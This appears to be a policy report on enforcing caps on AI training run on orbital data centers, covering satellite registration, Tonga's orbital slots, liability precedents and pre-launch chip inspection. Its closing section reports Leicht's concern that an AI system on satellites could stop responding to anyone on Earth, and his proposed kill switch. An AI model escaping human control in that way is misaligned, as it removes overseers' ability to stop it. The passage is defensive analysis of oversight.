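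The threshold refers to cumulative compute. A developer that did half the work in Virginia and half on satellites would have to add the two together, and one that used satellites from five different registers would have to add up the compute from all of them. A cap needs this aggregation rule, which is already law. The developer is also in the best position to know the total.

But the Act sets conditions for selling a model and does not cap its training. It largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could train a very large model in orbit and keep it for its own researchers without facing most of these duties. The Act also excludes models used only by an army or intelligence service. And European fines would do little to deter a company with no business in Europe.

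California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which closes part of the gap in the European law. The law defines a developer as a company that trains a model, wherever the computers are, so orbital training would count. Like the EU's Act, though, it allows a company to exceed the threshold if it meets the requirements.

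How a rule defines what it covers can matter more than its threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had two reporting requirements that would have applied very differently to satellites. One covered companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the machines were. The other covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, but only if the machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. An operator with enough satellites to reach 10^20 operations per second could easily have argued that they were not in a single data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any operator of an orbital data center could test the definition.

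A country that joined an agreement to cap AI training could prohibit every developer in its jurisdiction from training above what had been a reporting threshold, regardless of which state registered the satellites. It would still want the satellite operator's records to check against the developer's. When one company owns both the satellites and the AI laboratory, as SpaceX does, the same people would produce both sets of records, so an inspector would need a way to check them against the hardware.

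## Tonga's orbital slots and the choice of a convenient state

If one country put a compute limit into its satellite licenses, an operator could look for another country with lighter rules to register or license its satellite, a practice called registry shopping. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, is the best-known small country to have served foreign satellite companies. In 1990 it claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit. But Tonga sold priority in the use of radio frequencies, not lenient registration, so its history is only a partial guide to what an orbital data center operator could do.

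### Sixteen positions above the equator

Geostationary satellites share a single ring above the equator, and two that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close. In 1990 they had to stay about two degrees apart, which left room for about 180. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gave priority mainly to earlier filings. A government notified the ITU of the position and frequencies it wanted, and governments that filed later had to work around that claim. Filing was free, and the ITU did not ask for proof that anyone could pay for the satellite.

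Mats Nilson, an American, saw how a small country could use this procedure. He had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, a satellite organization with more than 125 member governments, and had noticed that Intelsat wasn't claiming positions in the Asia-Pacific region. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga’s Satellite Venture*, recounts that the FCC took back two American positions from Nilson's own company in 1985 because it lacked the money to use them. Two years later, Nilson was lobbying the king of Tonga to file for positions under rules that required no money.

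In April 1988 Tonga's acting prime minister agreed that a new company, Friendly Islands Satellite Communications (usually known as Tongasat), would be the kingdom's exclusive agent for satellite positions. The Supreme Court of Tonga's *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018) dates its incorporation to 1988, while van Fossen says it was registered in February 1989. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, began with 40% of the shares, and Nilson and another American had 20% each. Nilson hoped to lease every position for about $2 million a year, which would have raised the government's revenue by around a quarter.

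Accounts of the claim also differ. Van Fossen reports that Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions, almost 9% of the world's total, on March 23, 1990. According to another account, Tonga first filed in 1988, for 27 positions.

Five of Intelsat's member countries protested to the ITU that Tonga was breaking customary law by hoarding positions until it could lease them at a profit. In August 1990 Intelsat asked the ITU to change its rules. Columbia Communications, an American satellite company, asked the FCC not to approve ground stations that would use satellites in Tonga's positions. The objectors had a reasonable complaint about hoarding, since Tonga had no satellites and no need for 16 positions, but they were also protecting their business. Almost half of all geostationary positions already held American-owned satellites, and Intelsat aimed to earn at least 14% a year for its shareholders.

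The ITU and Tonga settled in June 1991. Tonga kept six positions, with rights until 1999, and gave up the others. It soon added three more, and with nine it was the sixth-largest claimant in the world. A country with no satellites of its own could now secure positions to hold, lease or even auction. Law-review articles, including Ezor (1993) and Thompson's *Space for Rent* (1996), discussed this precedent.

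### Leases, rivals and a seizure

Tongasat's main early customer was Rimsat, a company based in Fort Wayne, Indiana, but incorporated in the Caribbean tax haven of Nevis. Rimsat planned to fill Tonga's positions with cheap Russian satellites. One reached 134° East in August 1993, and two more were at 130° and 142.5° East by May 1994. A transponder, the part of a satellite that receives a signal and sends it back down, cost as little as $700,000 a year in a Tongan position, while the Australian company Optus charged more than $4 million. *Tonga Boosts Russian Space Program*, a Moscow Times report from the Baikonur launch site, credited Tonga with a vital role in bringing foreign capital to the Russian space industry.

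Other countries did not always respect Tonga's priority. In July 1992 an Indonesian company moved a secondhand satellite into the position at 134° East. After three months of failed diplomacy, Tonga threatened to put a satellite in an Indonesian position and jam the country's communications. The two governments met at the ITU in October 1993 and agreed to share the position, but they later disagreed about how long the arrangement would last. In 1996 Tonga complained of jamming from a transmitter on Sumatra, and talks in Sydney broke down in February 1997. The two sides finally adjusted both satellites so that each could operate.

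Rimsat had collapsed by then. It fell behind on its payments, and in September 1995 the Russians took over its two remaining satellites, which they controlled from their own ground station. An American federal court had already ruled against the takeover, but the Russians replied that no American court had jurisdiction over them. Protests from the State and Commerce Departments made no difference. Tonga held the rights to the orbital positions but had no way to command the satellites. The following month, Tongasat signed a cooperation agreement with Intersputnik, the Moscow organization that had received the satellites.

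The Rimsat case suggests that a cap could be hard to enforce through the courts. A judge in Indiana could wind up the company, but the Russians kept control of its satellites because they could send them commands. An orbital data center controlled from a country outside the cap would present the same problem.

Tonga later had to work to keep its positions. It bought an aging American-built satellite, renamed it Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70° East. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) notes that skeptics could see the satellite as a mere placeholder to stop the ITU from reclaiming the position. In 2006 Tongasat discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite at 130° East. Tonga eventually gave up its priority there, and China paid it $49.9 million, which the two governments called grant aid. Tongasat got the benefit of 93% of the money. According to RNZ's *Tongasat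 seeks legal costs from govt in China space case*, a court ruled in 2018 that the payments to the company were "invalid and unlawful".

### Slots and registers

Van Fossen writes that Tongasat was in effect offering a flag of convenience for satellites. The phrase describes the business well, because Tonga was cheap and its customers avoided the conditions that larger countries imposed. It is legally inaccurate, though, because a filing with the ITU and an entry on a register of space objects are separate acts with different effects.

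| | Orbital-slot filing | Registration of a space object |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Any ITU member state | Only a Launching State |
| When | Years before launch | After launch |
| What the state gains | Priority in using certain frequencies, and a position if the orbit is geostationary | Jurisdiction and control over the satellite |
| What it can charge for | Access to the position and frequencies | Its name on the register and its supervision |

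One state can have the claim to an orbital position while another has jurisdiction over the satellite in it, as happened with the Hong Kong satellite Apstar 1. China launched it in July 1994 to a position one degree from a satellite in a Tongan slot. After protests from Tonga and Japan, it moved to 138° East, another of Tonga's positions, and its owners began paying Tonga fees. But Britain had jurisdiction over Apstar 1 because it kept the satellite on its register until it handed Hong Kong to China in 1997. If a training cap agreement had existed then and the satellite had carried AI chips, Britain's membership would have mattered far more than Tonga's.

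A filing has some bearing on supervision. Lyall (1996), in *Paralysis by Phantom*, points out that licensing satellite communications is one of the main ways states carry out their duties under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. He thought a government that files for a company should be able to supervise it. He objected to entrepreneurs using small states as a "post-box", and suggested that the ITU return any filing if it had reason to doubt that the state could supervise its licensee. He did not expect such a rule soon.

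The rule would be a good one for orbital data centers, but the ITU would have to judge its members' competence. States also revise the radio rules by consensus, so a country that profited from filings could refuse to agree to the change.

### The ITU's measures against paper satellites

A "paper satellite" is one that exists only in an ITU filing. Lyall explains that a company with a real satellite had to coordinate with paper satellites that had been filed earlier, and it might make a real concession in exchange for a change to a design on paper. The ITU's staff also had to check every filing, whether or not anyone meant to build the satellite.

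The two main remedies governments considered in the mid-1990s were requiring evidence that a project was real and charging for filing. Britain and Luxembourg suggested a returnable deposit based on 2% of each satellite's cost, adjusted for the amount of spectrum. Roberts, in *A Lost Connection*, proposed auctioning positions and frequencies instead, which would have discouraged speculation but favored rich countries and companies.

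In 1997 the ITU's members decided to require evidence to support satellite filings. The current version of the rule, *Administrative due diligence applicable to some satellite radiocommunication services* (2023), requires a government to identify the operator, the manufacturer and the launch provider, and to give the contract dates, the number of satellites ordered and the launch site. If the information is incomplete when the deadline passes, the ITU cancels the filing. *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* reports that the ITU also began charging for its work in 1999, but only to recover costs, and that governments rejected fees aimed at discouraging excessive claims.

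The ITU's form would give members of a cap some useful information, because it includes the names of a satellite's operator and manufacturer, which the UN register does not. But the form doesn't cover processors, and a government can submit it as late as 30 days after the deadline for bringing the frequencies into use. By then the satellite may have been working for years.

Large constellations created a new version of the problem because an operator could launch one satellite and keep a claim to frequencies for thousands. In 2019 the ITU's members adopted deployment milestones. According to *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026), an operator must deploy 10% of its constellation within two years after an initial period, 50% within five years and all of it within seven, or lose its rights to the part it has not deployed.

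The milestones have not stopped ambitious filings. Falle, Wright and colleagues, in *One million (paper) satellites*, counted filings for more than 300 constellations, totaling over a million satellites, between 2017 and 2022. More than 900,000 of those satellites were filed for after the 2019 decision. By November 2025 the total had reached 1.8 million, according to an informal ITU estimate in *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of satellite interference with radio telescopes. An operator has seven years from filing to launch its first satellite, so many of these filings have yet to reach their first milestone. The milestones may eventually shrink them, but they place no burden on a speculator at the start.

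### Rwanda, SpaceX and other recent filings

In September 2021, Rwanda made the largest filing in Falle and colleagues' count, for two constellations called Cinnamon-217 and Cinnamon-937. The country's space agency told The New Times that the filings would secure the possibility of future launches and help make Rwanda a hub for the African space industry. Press reports linked the filings to E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler.

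Published figures for the larger constellation differ. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) gives 327,320, while Falle and colleagues give 337,320. The second figure is almost certainly right, because Space in Africa describes 27 groups of orbits, 26 of which contain 12,960 satellites each, and those 26 alone total 336,960.

In June 2023 France filed for another 116,640 satellites on E-Space's behalf. E-Space told Advanced Television that the French filing was in addition to its Rwandan filings, which were still active (*Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites*, 2023).

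Using several countries is common, and many of them are large ones with established regulators.

| Company | Countries that have filed for it |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States, Norway, Germany, Tonga |
| OneWeb | Britain, France, Mexico |
| E-Space | Rwanda, France |
| Omnispace | Papua New Guinea |
| Fleet Space | Solomon Islands |

SpaceX filed for a satellite network through Tonga in October 2023. De Selding, in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*, believes that this was the company's first use of Tonga. The network, named Esiafi II after the old satellite at 70° East, would occupy 288 orbital planes at altitudes of 350 to 614 km. Forrester (2023), in *SpaceX applies for 29,988 new satellites*, adds that SpaceX worked through Tongasat. Mezha.Media reported that the ITU's website at first listed only Tonga, and that the agency later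 confirmed SpaceX was behind the filing. The ITU could not say whether SpaceX meant to build additional satellites or only to use more frequencies.

Even with this filing, SpaceX remained subject to American regulation and needed a U.S. license. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) allowed it to operate up to 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites and to use frequencies in the same band as the Tongan filing. The order names the United States as the responsible administration. SpaceX may have wanted the Tongan filing for an early date in the ITU's queue or a second route to the frequencies.

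Falle and colleagues think companies probably compare countries' fees, scrutiny and openness before deciding where to file, which could produce flags of convenience. They do not accuse Rwanda, Papua New Guinea or Solomon Islands of bad faith, and they note that the ITU's procedure gives such countries a way into a growing industry. Nobody has yet shown that any of these filings moved a satellite out of a stricter state's jurisdiction.

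### Why satellites are harder to reflag than ships

A shipowner can choose almost any country's flag, because the law of the sea lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships and the required "genuine link" between ship and flag has no agreed definition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Falle and colleagues write that light regulation and lax enforcement in some countries result in ships with poor safety records.

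Satellites differ from ships in ways that both help and hinder a regulator. When a tanker spills oil, the flag state does not normally pay, because the claim is against the owner and its insurers. A Launching State has to pay for damage its space object causes, so a government has more reason to be selective about satellites than about ships.

Port inspections, however, have made up for much of the bad supervision by flag states. Since the 1980s, groups of countries have agreed to inspect foreign ships in their harbors and detain dangerous ones, whatever flag they fly. Satellites never come back for inspection, so launch is the only comparable opportunity, although an operator that keeps replacing old satellites must use a launch site repeatedly.

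### What limits registry shopping

Only a Launching State may register a satellite, and this is the strongest legal limit on choosing a convenient state. Tonga could file for an orbital position as soon as it found a customer, but it could not have registered the Russian satellites without taking some part in their launch.

Registering a satellite in one state also does not end other states' duties. If an American company registers its satellites abroad, the United States still has jurisdiction over the company and, on the usual view of Article VI, is still responsible for its activities in space. A company looking for a convenient state would therefore have to move its business there as well as register its satellites there.

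Liability discourages small countries from volunteering. Under the Liability Convention, a Launching State must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault, and for damage in space if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. This liability has no limit and continues after the satellite is sold. When there are several Launching States, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. A government that earns a few million dollars a year in fees could owe far more after one bad accident, though it could ask the operator for insurance and a promise to reimburse it.

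This gives a country a strong reason to check an operator's debris plans and finances but little reason to check its computing, because training a forbidden model causes no such damage. A country could therefore regulate flight safety carefully, have well-insured operators, and still be a haven for operators seeking to avoid a training cap.

Only about a dozen countries have put satellites into orbit from their own territory, and far fewer could launch a large data center. An operator that finds a state willing to register its data center still needs a rocket, and the country that provides the rocket can attach conditions or refuse.

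### How an operator could get around the limits

Only a Launching State may register a space object, but the unclear meaning of "procuring" a launch weakens this barrier. An operator could set up a subsidiary in a small country and have it sign the launch contract. That country would then have a reasonable argument that it had procured the launch and could register the satellites. The subsidiary might be little more than an address, since the Registration Convention has no equivalent of the law of the sea's "genuine link" requirement, which is itself weak.

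A satellite's registration can also change after launch. Sweden took over the registration of Marcopolo 1 after a Swedish company bought it in orbit. If more countries did the same, almost any state could become a registrar.

Roughly 75 of the UN's 193 members are not parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and roughly 115 are not parties to the Registration Convention. Customary law might still bind a country that has joined neither, but a government trying to enforce a cap against it would have to argue about which rules had become customary.

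However, joining neither treaty puts the country selling its services at a disadvantage. Other governments recognize jurisdiction over a satellite because of Article VIII and the practice based on it, so an operator that wants protection from interference by a stricter state would do better with a registrar whose rights are beyond dispute. The most attractive haven might well be a country that had joined every space treaty but declined to join the cap.

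### Moving a data center beyond a cap

Suppose the United States has joined a cap and an American company wants to train a model above it. The company creates a subsidiary in a small country that has not joined. The subsidiary buys the satellites, hires engineers to operate them and orders the launch. The small country registers the satellites.

If the rocket launches from Florida, the United States is also a Launching State and could refuse to agree to the foreign registration. The American parent company also remains subject to American courts. To escape American jurisdiction fully, it would have to give up control of the subsidiary or leave the United States itself. It could do either, but a company with American investors, staff and government contracts would lose a great deal.

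Launching elsewhere would be difficult. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democracies well placed for new launch sites serving sun-synchronous orbits, because rockets there can fly north or south over open water. But new sites would take years to build and license, and companies would also need a large rocket. If the rocket came from an American company, the United States could still set conditions. All six places also have close ties to the United States, so they are more likely to join an American-backed cap than to help companies avoid it.

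Restricting market access is a good way to constrain a commercial fleet. A satellite system licensed abroad needs the FCC's permission to serve American customers. The FCC granted OneWeb's petition for this permission and soon afterward considered one from the operator Space Norway (FCC, 2017). Members of a cap could refuse such permission to any data center whose state of registry had not accepted the limit. They could also close their ground stations to it, as Columbia wanted the FCC to do to Tonga's customers.

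A company that wants to train only one model would hardly be affected, because a single ground station in the small country could handle the little data involved. To affect it, members would have to ban use of the model itself. Leicht expects AI developers to depend on fewer customers as computing becomes scarcer, which could make such a ban less effective. A developer might also keep the model for its own research and sell nothing.

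Chip supply would constrain the operator earlier. A hundred satellites like SpaceX's AI1 would need the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s, a small order for the industry but too large to buy unnoticed if the members tracked sales. American export rules would help mainly if the operator shipped its chips to a foreign launch site. Leicht also points to solar panels, whose manufacture is highly concentrated in China. If China joined the cap, it could refuse to supply panels for satellites registered by non-members. This would be less precise than controlling chips, because ordinary satellites need panels too. An operator with only a hundred satellites might also find another supplier.

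These constraints work best against an operator that intends to stay in business. A large fleet needs paying customers and a steady supply of chips and launches to replace what wears out. But a hundred well-connected AI1 satellites might exceed the strictest proposed caps in about two months. Cutting off supplies once they were in orbit would be too late, so members would have to detect the plan when the subsidiary ordered its chips or booked its launches.

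A country with its own rockets and advanced chips could protect an operator from most of this pressure. The United States and China are the clearest candidates, and neither needs a small state to register its satellites. If both accepted the cap, a small state acting as a haven would depend on suppliers that those two governments could influence. If either stayed out, its companies could train in orbit under its jurisdiction, and registry shopping would be a minor concern.

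A small state could also sell its cooperation to either an AI company or the members of a cap. Tonga switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in November 1998, and van Fossen considers China's promise to help it earn money from the satellite positions a major reason. The $49.9 million that China later paid is about 0.1% of Forethought's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of orbital computing, so a large AI company could easily match it. Members of a cap could match it too, and they could offer or withhold things that a company cannot, such as aid, trade terms and access to their markets.

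## What happens when a state fails in its duties

A state might supervise its orbital data centers carelessly, or knowingly let a company on its register train a model above a cap. No cap is in force, so nobody has tested what other governments could do about it. The closest evidence comes from disputes over other satellites: a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that fell on Canada, an American startup that launched from India after the US government had refused permission, and two Starlink satellites that came close to China's space station.

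### Canada's claim over Kosmos 954

The Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which was powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's account in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a set of documents on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, the Soviet Union gave no warning. Its ambassador said that day that the reactor should burn up completely and that any surviving pieces might land near the Aleutian Islands, but search teams found fragments radioactive enough to kill.

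The cleanup lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million. In January 1979 Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out expenses it would have had anyway, such as regular government wages. It relied mainly on the Liability Convention's no-fault rule for damage on the ground. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use; it did not claim for injuries or wrecked buildings. It also argued that the satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty by entering its airspace and leaving debris behind.

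On April 2, 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of Canada's claim and a fifth of its costs. The agreement settles all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration (Government of Canada, 1981). It contains no mention of the Liability Convention and no admission that the Soviet Union owed anything under it. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* takes the settlement as evidence that states have never really used the Convention. Canada's claim is still the only one any state has made under the Convention.

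Canada's claim against the Soviet Union was unusually easy to prove. The debris lay on Canadian soil, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet representative had admitted at the UN that the satellite was Soviet. Canada still waited three years and received only half of what it had claimed. If negotiations don't settle a claim within a year, either state can request a three-member Claims Commission, but its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

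### Why liability rules miss a training run

The Liability Convention defines damage as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A forbidden training run causes none of these, even if it produces a model that other governments fear.

Fear alone does not count as damage. Canada justified part of its spending by a reasonable fear of further contamination, and a government that had spent money preparing for a dangerous model might try the same argument. The difference is that Canada's search teams were looking for debris that existed.

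The harm might come later, for example if someone uses a model trained in orbit to disable a hospital's computers and patients die. Their deaths would count as damage, but the claimant would have to show that a space object caused them. If the model was running on the ground by then, its connection to the satellites would be remote. The claim would be stronger if the model attacked from aboard a satellite, although the Convention's drafters were thinking of objects that fall or collide. The Convention also excludes damage to the Launching State's own nationals.

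Canada's sovereignty argument did not depend on physical damage in the same way. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, contends that the Liability Convention ruled out this argument. Even if Canada was right, the argument would not help here, because a satellite in orbit is not in any state's airspace.

Other members of a cap would therefore have to complain that the state had broken its promise, which they can do without proving damage. They could demand that the state stop the run and undo the result as far as possible. For a finished model, that would mean deleting the parameters, and it would be hard to prove that the developer had kept no copy.

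### Swarm goes to India

In December 2017 the FCC refused an application from Swarm Technologies, a Silicon Valley startup, to launch four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs. The agency was concerned that they would be hard to track. On January 12, 2018, Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian government rocket. SpaceNews reported that the Indian space agency's materials described the satellites but did not identify their owner.

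The FCC opened an investigation in March, after the launch became public. *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case*, from the American amateur radio association ARRL, reports that Swarm had exchanged signals with the satellites through ground stations in Georgia for more than a week. In that December's settlement, FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm paid $900,000 and accepted a compliance plan, which the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) says would run for five years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Wants to Fly the Sky With Tiny Cubesats*, these were the first satellites anyone had launched illegally.

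The United States did hold Swarm to account, and an FCC presentation to the UN space committee's legal subcommittee in 2024 used the case as an example of enforcement. But the FCC's refusal to license Swarm's satellites had not prevented their launch on a rocket in India. The simplest remedy would be for the launching country to require proof of a license from the operator's home state before it accepts a satellite.

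Enforcement at this pace could come too late for a training cap. The FCC began investigating about two months after the launch, and the penalty came nine months after that. In two months, a hundred of SpaceX's planned AI1 satellites could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP even if slow laser links left their chips idle most of the time. With ideal links, they would need only about four days. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, supported the settlement but thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad publicity to be a stronger deterrent (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). At Forethought's estimated prices, a hundred AI1 satellites would cost around $500 million, so a $900,000 penalty would add about 0.2% to the cost.

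### China's complaint about Starlink

The Starlink dispute is a closer parallel to a training run because the satellites had not damaged anything. In a note to the UN Secretary-General dated December 3, 2021, reproduced in Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* (2021), China said its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites while astronauts were aboard the station. The station avoided the first satellite on July 1, after it had descended from about 555 km to 382 km, near the station's height. It avoided the second on October 21, when that satellite was maneuvering in a way China could not predict.

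China cited Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, but did not ask for compensation. It also asked the Secretary-General to draw every party's attention to Article VI, to make the point that the United States must answer for SpaceX.

The American reply, the United Nations' *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022, official French version), did not dispute that. The United States affirmed that it meets its treaty obligations and supports well-regulated space activities by governments and companies. It did dispute the danger, saying that US Space Command had not found a high probability of collision in either case. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it or the satellites' operators before complaining to the UN, and that it wanted to handle such risks through direct talks. The reply fits either reading of Article VI,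 since a government that owed only reasonable supervision could have written the same thing.

China's foreign ministry rejected the American threshold for an emergency, saying the United States could not set one unilaterally (Zhao, 2022, *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*). Breaking Defense's *US rejects charge that Starlink satellites endangered China’s space station* notes that operators have no common standard for how close is too close, and that the UN space office has no official role in settling such disputes. Nobody ruled on the dispute, and both governments kept their positions.

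By December 2025 the roles had reversed, and a SpaceX executive complained that a Chinese launch had released nine satellites without coordinating with the operators of those already in orbit (Ma, *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*).

A cap would supply the agreed numerical limit that this dispute lacked, but the facts would be harder to establish. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell confirmed both encounters from tracking data, and SpaceNews reported that the October satellite seems to have passed within three kilometers of the station. Outsiders could not use tracking data to check the size of a training run.

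### What other states could lawfully do

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before going ahead with an activity if it has reason to expect "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities in space. Another state that expects such interference may request consultations. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 legal study of solar power satellites, says the duty to consult is firm but does not give other states a veto.

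A training run does not interfere with anyone's satellites, so it would not normally trigger either provision. A government could still invoke the Article's broader requirement to show "due regard" for other states' interests, but the accused state could answer that the requirement covers only interests in space. The drafters of a cap would do better to write their own consultation clause, with a deadline for handing over logs.

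Going to court is difficult because the Treaty does not give any court automatic power to hear disputes. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. An agreement setting a cap could require its members to accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance.

Without a court, a state can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful in response to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures must aim to bring the other state back into compliance and must be proportionate. The state taking them should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and it may not use force. Under certain treaties, one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the articles then allow any of them to respond as an injured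 state. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a training cap would resemble them because each member holds back on the understanding that the others do too. A member might, for instance, suspend a technology agreement with the offender.

| Response | What it requires | Main difficulty with a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations under Article IX | Expected interference with activities in space | A run seldom causes any |
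| Claim under the Liability Convention | Death, injury or property damage | There is usually none |
| Court case over the breach | Both states' consent to the court | The run may finish before the judgment |
| Countermeasures | A breach, and normally a prior demand | The accuser breaks the law if it is wrong about the breach |
| Refusing chips, launches or market access | Nothing, if no treaty promises them | May come too late for satellites already in orbit |
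| Security Council sanctions | A threat to peace, and no veto | The United States and China can both veto |

Economic sanctions can fall into several of these rows. Refusing to sell something that no treaty obliges a country to sell is unfriendly but lawful, so members can do it to a state that never joined the cap. Breaking a trade agreement requires a legal excuse, which may come from the agreement's own security exception or from an earlier breach by the other state.

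Members could also respond to a serious breach by suspending the cap. That might be lawful, but it would let them train the models they had agreed not to train.

### Interfering with someone else's satellite

A government that has lost patience might consider jamming the satellites, hacking them or shooting them down. All three would intrude on the state of registry's jurisdiction and control. Article IX would also require the government to consult first, because it would have good reason to expect that disabling a satellite would cause harmful interference.

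A temporary interruption is the easiest of these to defend as a countermeasure because it is reversible. But jamming the radio links would do little to a training run, because the operator could have uploaded the training data weeks earlier and the satellites would keep exchanging results by laser. Jamming might delay the return of the finished model until the operator found another ground station. Hacking could stop the processors, but a mistake might disable the systems that steer a satellite away from collisions.

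Shooting satellites down is far worse. The Lowy Institute warns that debris from an attack on an orbital data center could threaten unrelated satellites for years, including those used for weather forecasting and disaster response. It also warns that the target's government might see the attack as the start of a wider campaign. In 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium satellite at an altitude of about 790 km, producing thousands of fragments. Shooting down a hundred satellites could mean a hundred such events. The attacker would probably owe third countries compensation for the damage, since it could hardly deny fault.

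Leicht nevertheless makes what he calls a careful defense of anti-satellite weapons. He thinks a country might not dare start a reckless project in orbit if its rivals could destroy the satellites, and that the threat of debris would weigh most on whoever had the most satellites to lose. That may be true between great powers facing an extreme danger. The threat is much less believable as a penalty for exceeding 10^24 FLOP, because few governments would ruin an orbit they use themselves over a single training run.

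### No right to visit a satellite

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles "on the Moon and other celestial bodies" to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. It doesn't cover satellites orbiting the Earth, because they are not on a celestial body. Foreign inspectors could therefore ask to visit a data center on the Moon, but they have no such right for one in Earth orbit. Article X doesn't provide that right either. It only requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of space objects, and the governments concerned would have to agree on the terms.

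This gap matters because most plans for enforcing a cap depend on site visits. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals they compared use on-site inspectors. They also regard a full shutdown as a reliable last resort on the ground, because an operator with its chips in one building can cut the power from a single point. A constellation has no shared power supply to cut, since each satellite has its own solar panels.

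Even if the operator's government agreed to a visit, an inspecting spacecraft could photograph the satellite's panels and antennas but could not detect what its processors were calculating. The spacecraft would also have to fly close to the satellite, which creates the kind of danger China complained about.

Hidden computing hardware is easier to detect in orbit than on the ground. On the ground, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred AI1 satellites would use 12 MW, only just above that threshold, but nobody could hide them from telescopes. Members of a cap would know that the satellites existed and roughly how powerful they were, but could not reach them.

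### Checks before launch

Inspectors would therefore have to examine the hardware before launch, and the best place is probably the satellite factory. Leicht expects companies to mass-produce orbital data centers in central factories, so a small team could cover many satellites.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. For orbital computing, the satellite would take the place of the facility. Inspectors would match the serial numbers of its chips to the tracking records, test the equipment that counts operations, and measure how fast the satellite can exchange data with others. They would then seal the satellite. Officials at the launch site would check the seal and ask for a certificate issued by the state that intends to register the satellite. A certificate requirement might also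 have caught Swarm's unauthorized satellites before their launch from India.

Checking chips at the factory would also catch some that sales records missed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The roughly 8,000 needed for a hundred AI1 satellites could easily be among them.

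SpaceX hopes to launch thousands of satellites a year, so inspectors could not take each one apart. They could approve a design and then check a random sample of the satellites built to it. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and governments would probably refuse to open military satellites to inspection, which would leave a large exception in any such system.

A more basic problem is that an inspection before launch can show what a satellite can do, but not how its operator will later use it. A fleet that passes inspection as an inference service can receive training software by radio the next day. Inspectors could reduce this risk by requiring slow links between satellites, since a software update cannot replace hardware such as a laser terminal. But some legitimate services would need fast links, and better methods of distributed training will make slow links less of an obstacle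 to training. So a government would still need a way to stop the processors after launch.

### Leicht's case for a built-in shutdown

In August 2026 Leicht argued that legal authority over orbital data centers may not be enough if a company close to building superintelligence stops obeying the government, or if an AI system running on the satellites stops responding to anyone on Earth. Soldiers could not enter the data center, and a utility could not cut its power. The government could only shoot down its own industry's satellites or hope that the company would still obey a court order.

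He therefore wants remote oversight and a kill switch in place before companies launch enough computing power to be dangerous. For the most cautious, he suggests a dead man's switch that would shut down a constellation if it cut off contact with the ground.

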